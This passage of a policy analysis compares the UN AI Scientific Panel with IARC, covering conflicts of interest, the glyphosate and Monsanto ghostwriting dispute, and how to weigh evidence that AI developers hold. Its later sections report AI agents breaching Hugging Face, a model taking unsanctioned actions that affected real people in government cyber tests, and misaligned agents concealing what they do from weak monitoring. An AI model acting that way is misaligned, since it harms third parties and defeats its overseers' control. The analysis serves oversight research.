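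Some experts would refuse to serve if strangers could read about their investments, and the IPCC says it keeps its reporting burden low partly to encourage participation. But the IPCC relies on hundreds of authors, whereas the UN Panel had about 65 applicants for each seat. The Panel could lose many candidates and still fill every seat. It could also publish summaries, as IARC does, and leave out exact sums and private details.

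### Could company staff advise without deciding?

An AI body would lose more than IARC does by excluding company employees altogether. University scientists can buy a solvent and test it on rats, but they often cannot examine an unreleased AI model or the system that monitors it. The United Nations report notes that expertise in evaluating AI is concentrated where companies build it, and that even many advanced economies lack the skills to assess the leading models.

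A ban would also make the Panel's geographical balance harder to achieve. Ethiopia's member, for instance, works for Microsoft in Kenya. In countries with few AI laboratories, a foreign company may employ many of the leading specialists, so a seemingly neutral ban would leave those countries with fewer people to nominate.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise before the Panel existed. A core committee would consist of experts without direct ties to industry or government. An industry council would advise it, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. If there were one group for each of the seven domains in the Panel's first report, up to 21 such experts could take part. They might have more power than IARC's Invited Specialists, however, because working groups would approve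 preliminary drafts for publication, and experts with industry ties would share in that decision unless the rules excluded them.

A role closer to IARC's would let company staff explain how they ran a test, correct factual errors and answer questions. They would have to disclose their interests publicly and leave before the members graded the evidence. The Panel could introduce this without new authority, since the UN General Assembly already allows it to consult outside experts informally. A formal role would also be more transparent, because the resolution's disclosure rule covers candidates and members but not the outsiders they consult informally.

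The Panel should not copy IARC's exception for exposure, because the Panel's findings on AI depend heavily on safeguards and terms of release. Companies know the most about both, but they also have the strongest reason to make their safeguards look effective. Their staff could supply and explain the figures, while independent members write the text and decide how far to trust those figures.

The General Assembly appointed the present members until February 2029, so recusal is the most practical way to manage their conflicts of interest before then. Recusal would be simple for a brief about one company. Anyone who works for that company, one of its main investors or a close competitor would take no part in drafting or approving the brief. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, so a rule that covered only direct employers would have let a Microsoft employee help approve September's brief.

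Recusal is harder for an annual report, because a finding about advanced AI in general affects every large developer. If the four members from US technology firms stayed out of the chapters on advanced models and safeguards, 36 people would remain to write them. The four could still answer questions about those chapters, and could take full part in chapters on other topics, such as agriculture or education, if their employers had no significant stake in the findings.

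## What did the glyphosate dispute do to IARC?

In March 2015, IARC placed glyphosate, the world's most heavily used weedkiller, in Group 2A, probably carcinogenic to humans. Regulators in the United States and Europe examined much of the same evidence and concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. The classification triggered a warning law in California and helped set off more than 100,000 legal claims against Monsanto, which developed glyphosate and sold it as Roundup. The classification still stands. The legal consequences that others attached to it gave Monsanto a strong reason to discredit IARC.

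### What IARC found

The Working Group had 17 experts from 11 countries, according to IARC. IARC's full monograph, *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), reports limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans, sufficient evidence that it does in animals, and strong evidence of two mechanisms by which it might.

The human evidence concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. Most of it came from case–control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. Three such studies, one American and two Swedish, adjusted for other pesticides and found odds ratios of 2.1, 1.85 and 1.51. An odds ratio of 2.1 means that the odds of having used glyphosate were about twice as high among people with the cancer. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two lower figures were 0.55 to 6.2 and 0.77 to 2.94. Both include 1, which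 means no association, so chance could explain either result. A small French study found no association.

The Agricultural Health Study, which follows American farmers and other pesticide users over many years, also found no clear association. Its relative risk was 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.9. The study records exposure before anyone falls ill, which is an important advantage over case–control studies, where people with cancer may search their memories harder for a cause. The Working Group judged that the positive studies made a causal link credible but did not establish it.

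The most important animal evidence came from two feeding studies in mice. In one, kidney tumours that are rare in that strain became more common in males as the dose rose. In the other, males showed a similar trend in haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. Females showed no significant increase in either study. Results in rats were mixed, with some increases in benign tumours.

The mechanistic evidence indicated that glyphosate damages genetic material and causes oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that can injure cells. In one study, residents of three out of four areas had more chromosome damage in their blood after aircraft sprayed a glyphosate product nearby than before. But tests of glyphosate itself in bacteria were consistently negative.

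Under the rules of the time, limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals were enough to place glyphosate in Group 2A, and the mechanistic evidence supported that classification. Under IARC's current table, glyphosate would also be in Group 2A if a Working Group found strong mechanistic evidence in human cells, but it would move to Group 1 if the group found such evidence in exposed people.

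### Why the regulators disagreed

| Body | Conclusion on glyphosate |
|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans |
| Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through diet |

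People often explain the disagreement as one between hazard and risk. That explanation fits JMPR's assessment, which covered only residues in food. The highest dose in the mouse study with the kidney tumours was 4,500 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, equivalent to 315 g of glyphosate a day for a 70 kg adult. A tumour at that dose may reveal a hazard without implying any noticeable risk from glyphosate residues in bread.

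The explanation does not account for EFSA's position, because EFSA used the word "hazard" and still disagreed with IARC. EPA's conclusion rests on a judgement about whether glyphosate causes cancer, as well as on how much of it people are exposed to. Both agencies therefore disagreed with IARC about the science.

EPA called glyphosate a "possible human carcinogen" in 1985 because of the kidney tumours in the same mouse study. The National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026) recounts that EPA's outside advisers found the data equivocal, and that EPA changed the classification to "evidence of non-carcinogenicity" in 1991 after a further animal study. IARC's experts relied on a test for a trend across all the doses, whereas EPA gave more weight to whether any single dose group differed clearly from the untreated animals.

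Both approaches have a rationale. A trend test can detect an effect too small to show up in any one group of 50 mice. But an animal study examines many organs in both sexes, and if researchers made 40 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, they would expect about two false alarms. Because the kidney tumours are rare, chance is a less likely explanation for them, but it remains possible.

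The agencies also read different studies. IARC uses only public evidence, while regulators receive confidential studies from manufacturers. In a 2019 paper, the economist Charles Benbrook compared the tests for genetic damage that EPA and IARC had listed. EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which were negative, while IARC relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which were positive.

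Benbrook has testified for people suing Monsanto, but the comparison is based on the agencies' own tables. It does not show which set of studies is closer to the truth. Companies have an incentive to design and report tests favourably, while journals and academics may prefer positive results to negative ones. Manufacturers' studies are still valuable to regulators, who can use the standard protocols and raw data to check an analysis in detail.

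Benbrook also found that EPA concentrated on pure glyphosate and ordinary exposure through food, whereas IARC gave more weight to the products people spray and to exposure at work. These products contain other ingredients, including surfactants that help glyphosate enter the plant. In some cell studies that IARC reviewed, glyphosate alone had a weaker effect than the commercial product, or none. A surfactant might therefore cause a farmer's cancer, and an assessor who tested only pure glyphosate would miss the danger. However, the other ingredients cannot account for IARC's whole finding, because the main animal studies it relied on used glyphosate alone.

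In 2022, a federal appeals court found that EPA had not adequately supported its "not likely" conclusion and set aside that part of its decision. In December 2025, an EPA spokesman said a new assessment should be ready for public comment in 2026, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

### What later studies of people found

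The most important new human evidence was an updated analysis of the same American cohort, published by Andreotti and colleagues in 2018. It covered 54,251 pesticide users, about 83% of whom had used glyphosate. The quarter of glyphosate users with the heaviest use had a relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma of 0.87 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20) compared with people who had never used it. This is reassuring, though it does not rule out an increase in risk of up to 20%.

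The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, defends IARC's critics in *Claims That Criticism of IARC Are Industry-Driven*. It calls the cohort "far superior" to the studies behind IARC's finding. The cohort is much larger and less open to faulty memory. But over a third of the participants did not answer the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later pesticide use, and errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect.

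In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined the cohort with five case–control studies. They focused on the most heavily exposed people, in whom any effect should be easiest to see. The combined relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma was 1.41, with a confidence interval from 1.13 to 1.75. About 2% of Americans develop the disease during their lives. If the whole 41% increase were causal and lasted a lifetime, about 28 in 1,000 heavily exposed people would develop it instead of 20.

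The two papers differ partly because Zhang and colleagues took a relative risk of 1.12 from the cohort rather than the headline 0.87. The higher figure comes from an analysis that ignored the most recent 20 years of exposure. Allowing for a long delay between exposure and cancer is reasonable, but another team could reasonably have chosen differently. The combined result also depends on the case–control studies, and combining studies does not remove any bias they share.

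A third analysis does not clearly support either side. Leon and colleagues (2019) pooled cohorts of more than 300,000 farmers from France, Norway and the United States, and found a relative risk of 0.95 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma overall. For one common subtype, the relative risk was 1.36 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.85). Together, these studies suggest that a large effect on farmers is unlikely but a small one is possible. IARC's description of the evidence as "limited" is still fairly accurate.

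### The charges against IARC

The first charge concerned Aaron Blair, a senior investigator on the Agricultural Health Study who chaired the Working Group. In a summary of its case, Monsanto alleged that Blair had seen a 2013 draft of a much larger analysis of the cohort, which found no link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma. It also alleged that the Working Group never had access to the draft. Reuters reported the story in June 2017. Domel, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, reported that Blair told Reuters the data would have altered IARC's analysis.

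IARC replied that its rules exclude unpublished results, that the Working Group had considered the cohort's published findings, and that the later analysis agreed with them. It also quoted Blair's sworn testimony that nothing Monsanto's lawyers had presented changed the opinions he held at the meeting. He could consistently have believed that the new data would change the analysis but not his conclusion. IARC weakened its reply by citing "new data on increased leukemia risk" from the cohort. The relative risk for the type of leukaemia concerned was 2.44, but its confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 6.32, so the increase could easily have been due to chance.

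The missing data might not have changed the classification. Even if they had persuaded the Working Group to lower the human evidence from limited to inadequate, sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence from human cells would still lead to Group 2A under IARC's current table. But readers had a right to know that the chair knew of a large unpublished analysis with evidence against a cancer link. IARC could require members to declare such results, and could mention them in the monograph without using them to decide the classification.

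Gillam reports in *Reuters' Kate Kelland promoted false narrative about IARC and Aaron Blair* that court filings later showed Monsanto had supplied Reuters with the documents and a set of talking points. Gillam wrote this for a group that campaigns against the pesticide industry. Monsanto's role is a reason to check the story carefully, but it does not make the question about Blair's data less legitimate.

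The second charge was that someone had altered the monograph to make glyphosate look worse. Reuters compared a draft with the published text and found ten changes to the chapter on animal studies. According to a passage of the story quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, each change deleted a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate causes tumors or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not find out who made the changes.

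IARC answered that most of the differences concerned one review article, which a Monsanto scientist had co-written. The Working Group had decided that the article gave too little detail to check its conclusions, so it removed those conclusions. IARC added that its staff do not write or revise the text, and that the group as a whole is responsible for changes. A Monsanto observer had attended the meeting and, according to IARC (2017), told the press that the meeting had followed the agency's procedures.

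This explanation is plausible, since rejecting one favourable source would push every related edit in the same direction. But it is difficult to verify, because IARC publishes no record of why a Working Group changes its drafts. Reuters obtained the draft from Monsanto, so IARC faced an embarrassing leak with no official explanation of the edits to offer.

The third charge concerned Christopher Portier, a statistician who attended as an Invited Specialist and later worked for law firms suing Monsanto. At the time of the meeting, IARC knew of no contract between him and those firms. It had kept him out of the Working Group because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, and had disclosed that interest two months before the meeting. Neither the Working Group members nor the Monsanto observer reported any improper influence.

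Critics pointed out that Portier had also chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review in 2014. That group had 21 members and recommended more than 80 agents, and IARC's staff chose which to evaluate. The rules on conflicts of interest appear to have worked during the meeting, but they did not cover what experts did afterwards. In a letter to members of the US Congress, IARC (2018) wrote that it could "bear no responsibility" for Portier's later activities. A ban on paid litigation work for a year or two after a classification would have prevented much of the damage, though it would also have deterred some experts.

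Monsanto's lawyers also put pressure on the scientists. They served wide-ranging subpoenas on Working Group members in the United States and their employers, demanding drafts, emails and other communications, according to IARC (2016). After several members complained of demands to justify their scientific positions, the agency issued a statement comparing the campaign to the tobacco industry's methods (IARC, 2017). Defendants in a lawsuit are entitled to seek relevant evidence, but an expert who works unpaid for IARC for eight days may not volunteer again if the work leads to months of dealing with lawyers.

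The dispute also changed how IARC works with the rest of WHO. JMPR, which WHO helps to run, contradicted IARC's glyphosate finding within about a year. In May 2017, IARC's Governing Council encouraged a formal procedure for coordinating hazard and risk assessments. The 2023 joint release on aspartame followed the same approach.

### What the court documents showed about Monsanto

Lawyers for cancer patients obtained Monsanto's internal records, and many became public through a court case in 2017. They show that in February 2015, before the Working Group met, the company had a plan for organising public criticism of an unfavourable classification.

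In an email from the same month, Monsanto executive William Heydens discussed a new scientific review of glyphosate. Hiring outside experts in every field would be expensive, so he suggested that the company could "ghost-write" some sections, California Insider reported. The outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had "handled" a 2000 paper by Williams, Kroes and Munro this way.

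That paper, published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans and became one of the most cited articles on glyphosate. The journal took no action when the email became public in 2017. Its current editor, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him directly until July 2025, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction after studying the paper's influence.

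Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) dates the retraction notice to November 2025. A group of scientists who oppose the retraction dates it to 29 November, while Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To ‘Critical Issues’* (2025) gives 5 December. The notice probably first appeared online on the earlier date.

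Van den Berg gave three main reasons. Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the article without being named as authors. The named authors may have received undisclosed payment from the company, according to the notice (quoted in Nestle 2026). They had based their conclusions about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed. Williams, the only surviving author, did not reply to the editor. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the acknowledgements properly described the company's contribution.

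In July 2026, 66 scientists demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the notice identified no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to other companies, and that later reviews with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. They are right that the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, and they report that van den Berg took no position on that question.

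Their case on authorship is weaker. Readers of a safety review cannot check every choice about which studies to include, so they need to know whether the manufacturer wrote it. One of the later reviews that the group cites as confirmation was led by Helmut Greim, who signed the editorial, and a Monsanto scientist was among his co-authors. Another is the 2016 review by expert panels that grew out of the plan in Heydens's email. Its journal later published a correction because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

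None of this shows the regulators were wrong. EFSA had judged in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, because it examined the underlying studies itself. But Monsanto had accused IARC of hidden influence while concealing its own, and the emails gave jurors a reason unrelated to toxicology to distrust the company.

### How the classification gained legal force

California's Proposition 65, a 1986 state law, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed carcinogens. State officials must list agents with some IARC classifications without weighing the evidence again. In 2017, California listed glyphosate as a chemical "known to the state of California to cause cancer", although IARC had found only that it was "probably" carcinogenic, with limited evidence in humans.

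The state did allow for exposure by setting a daily intake of 1,100 micrograms of glyphosate below which businesses need not warn anyone. But the listing came first, and a company that wanted to rely on the threshold might have to prove in court that its product stayed below it. In 2019, EPA announced that it would not approve labels carrying the cancer warning. In November 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that requiring the warning for glyphosate violated companies' freedom of speech, because the warning was not "purely factual and uncontroversial".

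In the lawsuits, by contrast, IARC's finding did not bind the jury. In 2018, Vince Chhabria, the judge overseeing the federal cases, ruled that a hazard assessment alone was too abstract to prove a plaintiff's case. Plaintiffs needed experts who could testify that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma at exposures people actually experience. Jurors heard those experts and Monsanto's, and in many trials also read the company's emails.

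A dozen juries found that Roundup had caused the plaintiffs' cancer, although Monsanto won other trials. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), the company settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion. About 65,000 cases were still pending in state courts in July 2026. Monsanto has stopped selling glyphosate-based Roundup to American households, though EPA never required it to.

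A jury may be a poor judge of epidemiology, and a verdict about one person does not settle whether a chemical causes cancer in general. In announcing its brief to the Supreme Court, the American Tort Reform Association, a business lobby, complained that state courts were letting IARC and paid experts override EPA. But the trials revealed evidence of ghostwriting that neither regulators nor journals had found.

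### What the Supreme Court decided

John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in Missouri, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the company had not warned him about cancer. Monsanto appealed, arguing that federal law determined what its label could contain.

On 25 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. The federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and manufacturers need the agency's permission to change an approved label. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* explains that the majority reasoned that a jury verdict demanding a warning would add a requirement of the kind the law forbids.

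Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disagreed about what federal law required. The same statute prohibits any label that lacks a warning necessary to protect health. In Jackson's view, EPA's approval is only a judgement that a label meets this standard, and that judgement may be wrong. A state jury could therefore enforce the standard without adding to it.

The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer or whether EPA had assessed the evidence correctly. People can still bring claims that don't depend on the label, such as that Monsanto designed Roundup badly or committed fraud. Hjelmaas expects companies to invoke the ruling beyond pesticides, under other federal labelling laws, but The Regulatory Review's article argues that it rested on one provision of one statute.

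### The trouble with automatic consequences

IARC designed its groups to rank the strength of evidence, and California used them to decide who must issue a warning. Once a classification has that effect, a great deal of money can depend on a dispute about whether some mouse tumours were due to chance. In a 2018 briefing, IARC linked the attacks on it to three financial interests, all of which depended on decisions it did not control: the renewal of glyphosate's licence in Europe, the American lawsuits and California's decision to list the chemical.

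One advantage of automatic rules is that they stop a regulator that is short of staff or close to an industry from ignoring an unwelcome finding for years. California's voters had reason to want a law that did not depend on officials' willingness to act. But the law could have required officials to act without dictating what they did. For example, a Group 2A finding could have required the regulator to publish an exposure assessment within a year, and then either order a warning or explain why none was needed. This would have stopped regulators from ignoring the finding without letting the people who wrote it decide the consequences.

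The Supreme Court's ruling creates a similar problem for EPA. The agency's approval of a label now protects a manufacturer from claims that the label should have warned of cancer. Companies therefore have more to gain from influencing EPA, and campaigners have more reason to attack it. The agency was already under political pressure from both directions. In February 2026, President Trump ordered support for glyphosate production, while activists in the Make America Healthy Again movement, many of them Trump supporters, want to limit the chemical's use.

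Legislators could easily repeat California's mistake with AI. If a law banned the release of any model with a capability that the UN Panel had graded as a well-established hazard, developers would have billions of dollars at stake in whether the Panel called the evidence "limited" or "sufficient". They would then have good reason to subpoena every member's emails. A safer law would use the grade to set a deadline for a national regulator to examine who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. The regulator could still block the release, but it would have to defend that decision with evidence about risk.

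## How should an AI body use evidence that developers hold?

AI developers can test a model before outsiders know it exists, and they decide which results to publish. The UN Panel does not run its own tests and cannot demand anyone's records, so it needs a rule for how far to trust evidence that developers produced or selected.

### How dependent is the UN Panel?

In the United Nations report of July 2026, the Panel warns that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety testing methods, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

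A week later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accused the Panel of relying on the same kind of evidence. They said its capability claims rested heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and the estimated doubling time of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. They wanted the Panel to explain how it corrects for this.

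The sources behind those figures only partly support the accusation. The Panel took its benchmark data from Epoch AI, a research institute, and drew on METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for its graph of task lengths. Neither sells AI models. But the benchmark graph shows the "best published score", so readers cannot tell whether the developer or an outsider ran each test.

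In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the three benchmarks in the graph. Epoch AI tested the released version the following April and found that it solved about 10%. The released version was a different model and used less computing power, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated. Still, anyone who relied on the first figure would have overestimated what the released version could do. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath, so "developer-adjacent" is a fair description of that benchmark.

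Other figures can only have come from developers. The Panel writes that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code, which no outsider could have counted. "Reportedly" is a useful warning, but the Panel does not mark its evidence this way consistently. When the United Nations announced the report, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the findings on AI divides "independently verified", but the Panel had reviewed existing research, which is not the same as checking the original measurements.

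### Does the sponsor affect the result?

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that synthesises medical research, Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often (confidence interval 19% to 37%). If half of the independent studies of a product had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%). Only four papers gave usable figures on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship affected the reporting of harms.

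Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference on most standard signs of bias, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments, and sponsored studies were better at concealing who received which treatment. But a company can influence results in ways these checks miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. The gap could also arise without bias if companies sponsor trials of better drugs. The reviewers also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies.

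Nobody appears to have done an equivalent review of AI safety tests. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that more than half of the AI faculty at four leading universities whose funding was known had received money from large technology firms. Such ties are therefore common, but the paper did not compare the results of funded and unfunded work. A proper comparison of developers' and outsiders' safety tests would need many models that both had tested in the same way.

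Without one, an AI body should not apply the 27% from medicine to AI. The direction of the bias may also differ. A drug company wants its product to look effective and harmless. An AI company has similar reasons to play down risks, but a report that its model is alarmingly capable may also attract customers and investors. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that AI companies' accounts of startling behaviour by their agents serve "to hype the models". A panel therefore can't assume that a company's bad news about its own model is true just because it seems to go against the company's interests.

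### What the Panel had for its September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tests how well a body can work from evidence that others hold. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for the brief, lists the sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. It mentions no records that the Panel obtained itself.

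Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report in late August.

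For METR's check, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI had limited the study to that week. But the Panel's brief covers activity between May and July, so for much of that time the Panel presumably had little besides OpenAI's own account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had said explicitly that it would answer a specific set of questions and not look for root causes.

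From this evidence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that greater capability can help misaligned AI systems find loopholes and conceal what they do. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), describes the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the "immediate lesson" and then raises a graver concern about how companies train agents. The Panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It left open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can understand and plan around them, and it made no recommendations.

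These conclusions fit the evidence. A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and METR's week at OpenAI helped to document this one. The Panel was right not to guess how often it happens, because one case can't show that.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson dispute the interpretation. They see an ordinary failure of secure design and corporate oversight, and object to treating the text that agents write while working as a record of the agents' motives. The Panel had already said in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. The critics reply that the Panel ignores this caveat elsewhere, as when it suggests that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

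Records of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided would help more with that dispute than further agent logs, which would not settle it because both sides can read the same text differently. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but METR was there to study the agents' behaviour. If a company shows outsiders its agents' logs but not its management records, their findings will tend to be about the agents, whether or not the company intends this.

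### What the public could not see at Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models were misaligned and might cause a catastrophe, and rated it as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the internal version for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

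Someone who read only the public version might have reached the same rating while trusting the monitoring too much. In July 2026 this would have made little difference. It will matter more as models improve, because limited capability will offer less protection and the case for low risk will depend more on monitoring.

METR agreed to different terms for each of its 2026 investigations, and the terms affected how much readers could learn:

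| Investigation | What METR could examine | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August | Six days at OpenAI, mostly on one week of activity | Redact; METR noted any further redactions that mattered |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact; it redacted nothing |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact; METR could disclose that it had |

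The third investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so even full access left METR and Anthropic's own researchers uncertain.

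METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

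METR saw non-public material for all three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and was more sceptical than the company each time. This shows that outsiders with access can reach a different view from the one a company publishes. It does not show that Anthropic hides bad news, since METR might also have been more sceptical than the company if it had seen only the public evidence.

Access can also lead to firmer conclusions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that deep access in an earlier project allowed METR to make a statement about the limits of risk without its usual caveats. Preparing for an outside review can also turn up evidence that a company did not know it had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The search found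 three, and Anthropic discovered a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### Four rules, one claim

A body could adopt any of four rules for evidence that developers hold: admit only what is public, let cleared reviewers see confidential material, grade evidence by who produced it and who could check it, or require independent replication. A claim in Anthropic's August report shows how these rules differ. The company argues that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", partly because it monitors what its models do inside the company. A panel would have to judge whether that monitoring would catch a model doing serious damage.

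Under a public-evidence rule like IARC's, the panel would read the public version, including its appendix on how the monitoring works and where it falls short. Anyone could check the panel's reasoning against the same document. But the panel would never learn of the withheld examples, and might rate the monitoring more highly than METR did. The rule can keep company studies that favour a product out of IARC's reviews, but here it would exclude evidence against the company's claim. A strict panel could refuse to accept any claim whose evidence it can't inspect, but it could then say little about most of what happens inside AI companies.

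If the panel admitted confidential evidence, a few cleared members could read the internal report and would probably find the same weakness as METR. The public and the other members would have to take their word for it. This is awkward for a panel with members from China, Russia and the United States, because an American company might refuse to show security details to some of them. Reviewers who depend on a company for access may also soften their criticism to keep it. METR criticised the February report and Anthropic later gave it much more access, which is mildly reassuring, but another company might react differently.

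Under the third rule, the panel would use all the evidence it could get and attach two labels to each item. The labels for some of the evidence discussed here might read:

| Evidence | Who produced it | Who outside the producer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that AI writes | Developers | Nobody |
| How well Anthropic's monitoring works | Developer | METR, from the internal report |
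| How OpenAI's agents behaved | Developer | METR, mainly for one week |
| Unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 in British tests | Government institute | Anthropic, from the transcripts |

The panel could then report that Anthropic thinks serious harm will probably be mitigated, and that the only outside reviewers to see the internal report thought the monitoring was weaker than it appeared from public information. METR (2026) similarly listed public and non-public evidence separately in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

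This rule adds complexity. The labels describe the source of evidence but not its quality. A careless university test could look better than a careful company one, so the panel would still have to judge the methods. Companies might also hire a friendly reviewer to improve their label. The second column would need to name the reviewers and the limits on what they saw, because "externally reviewed" could describe either six days at OpenAI or an afternoon spent viewing slides.

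Replication would provide the strongest evidence. An independent team could instruct AI agents to attempt forbidden actions inside Anthropic and count how many the monitoring missed. If the team staged 60 attempts and the monitoring caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a miss. Even then, staged attempts might be easier to catch than real ones, and Anthropic might have changed the monitoring before the team published.

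A government body can sometimes test a model without relying on the developer's results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 for cyber capabilities and found unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute reported this in August, and in October it and Anthropic each published an analysis. Few countries could run such a test, and nobody outside a company can repeat a test on a model it has not shared. A strict rule that evidence must be replicated would also have kept the Panel from considering the Hugging Face breach, since no one should repeat it.

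The third rule is the best default because it excludes no evidence, and the other three can set limits on its grades. A panel could decline to call any reassuring claim well established unless someone outside the company had checked it. For the few claims that a government might rely on heavily, such as a claim that a company can contain its most capable model, the panel could ask for confidential review immediately and replication when possible. Evidence that anyone can inspect would receive the highest mark for checking.

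The labels would also show how few outsiders check the evidence. METR supplied the Panel's data on task lengths in July and the independent investigation for the Panel's September brief, and it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. If METR made a systematic mistake or lost its access, several pieces of evidence that seem separate would all be weaker. Governments that want a reliable UN Panel therefore have a reason to pay for more evaluators.

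### Asking without the power to compel

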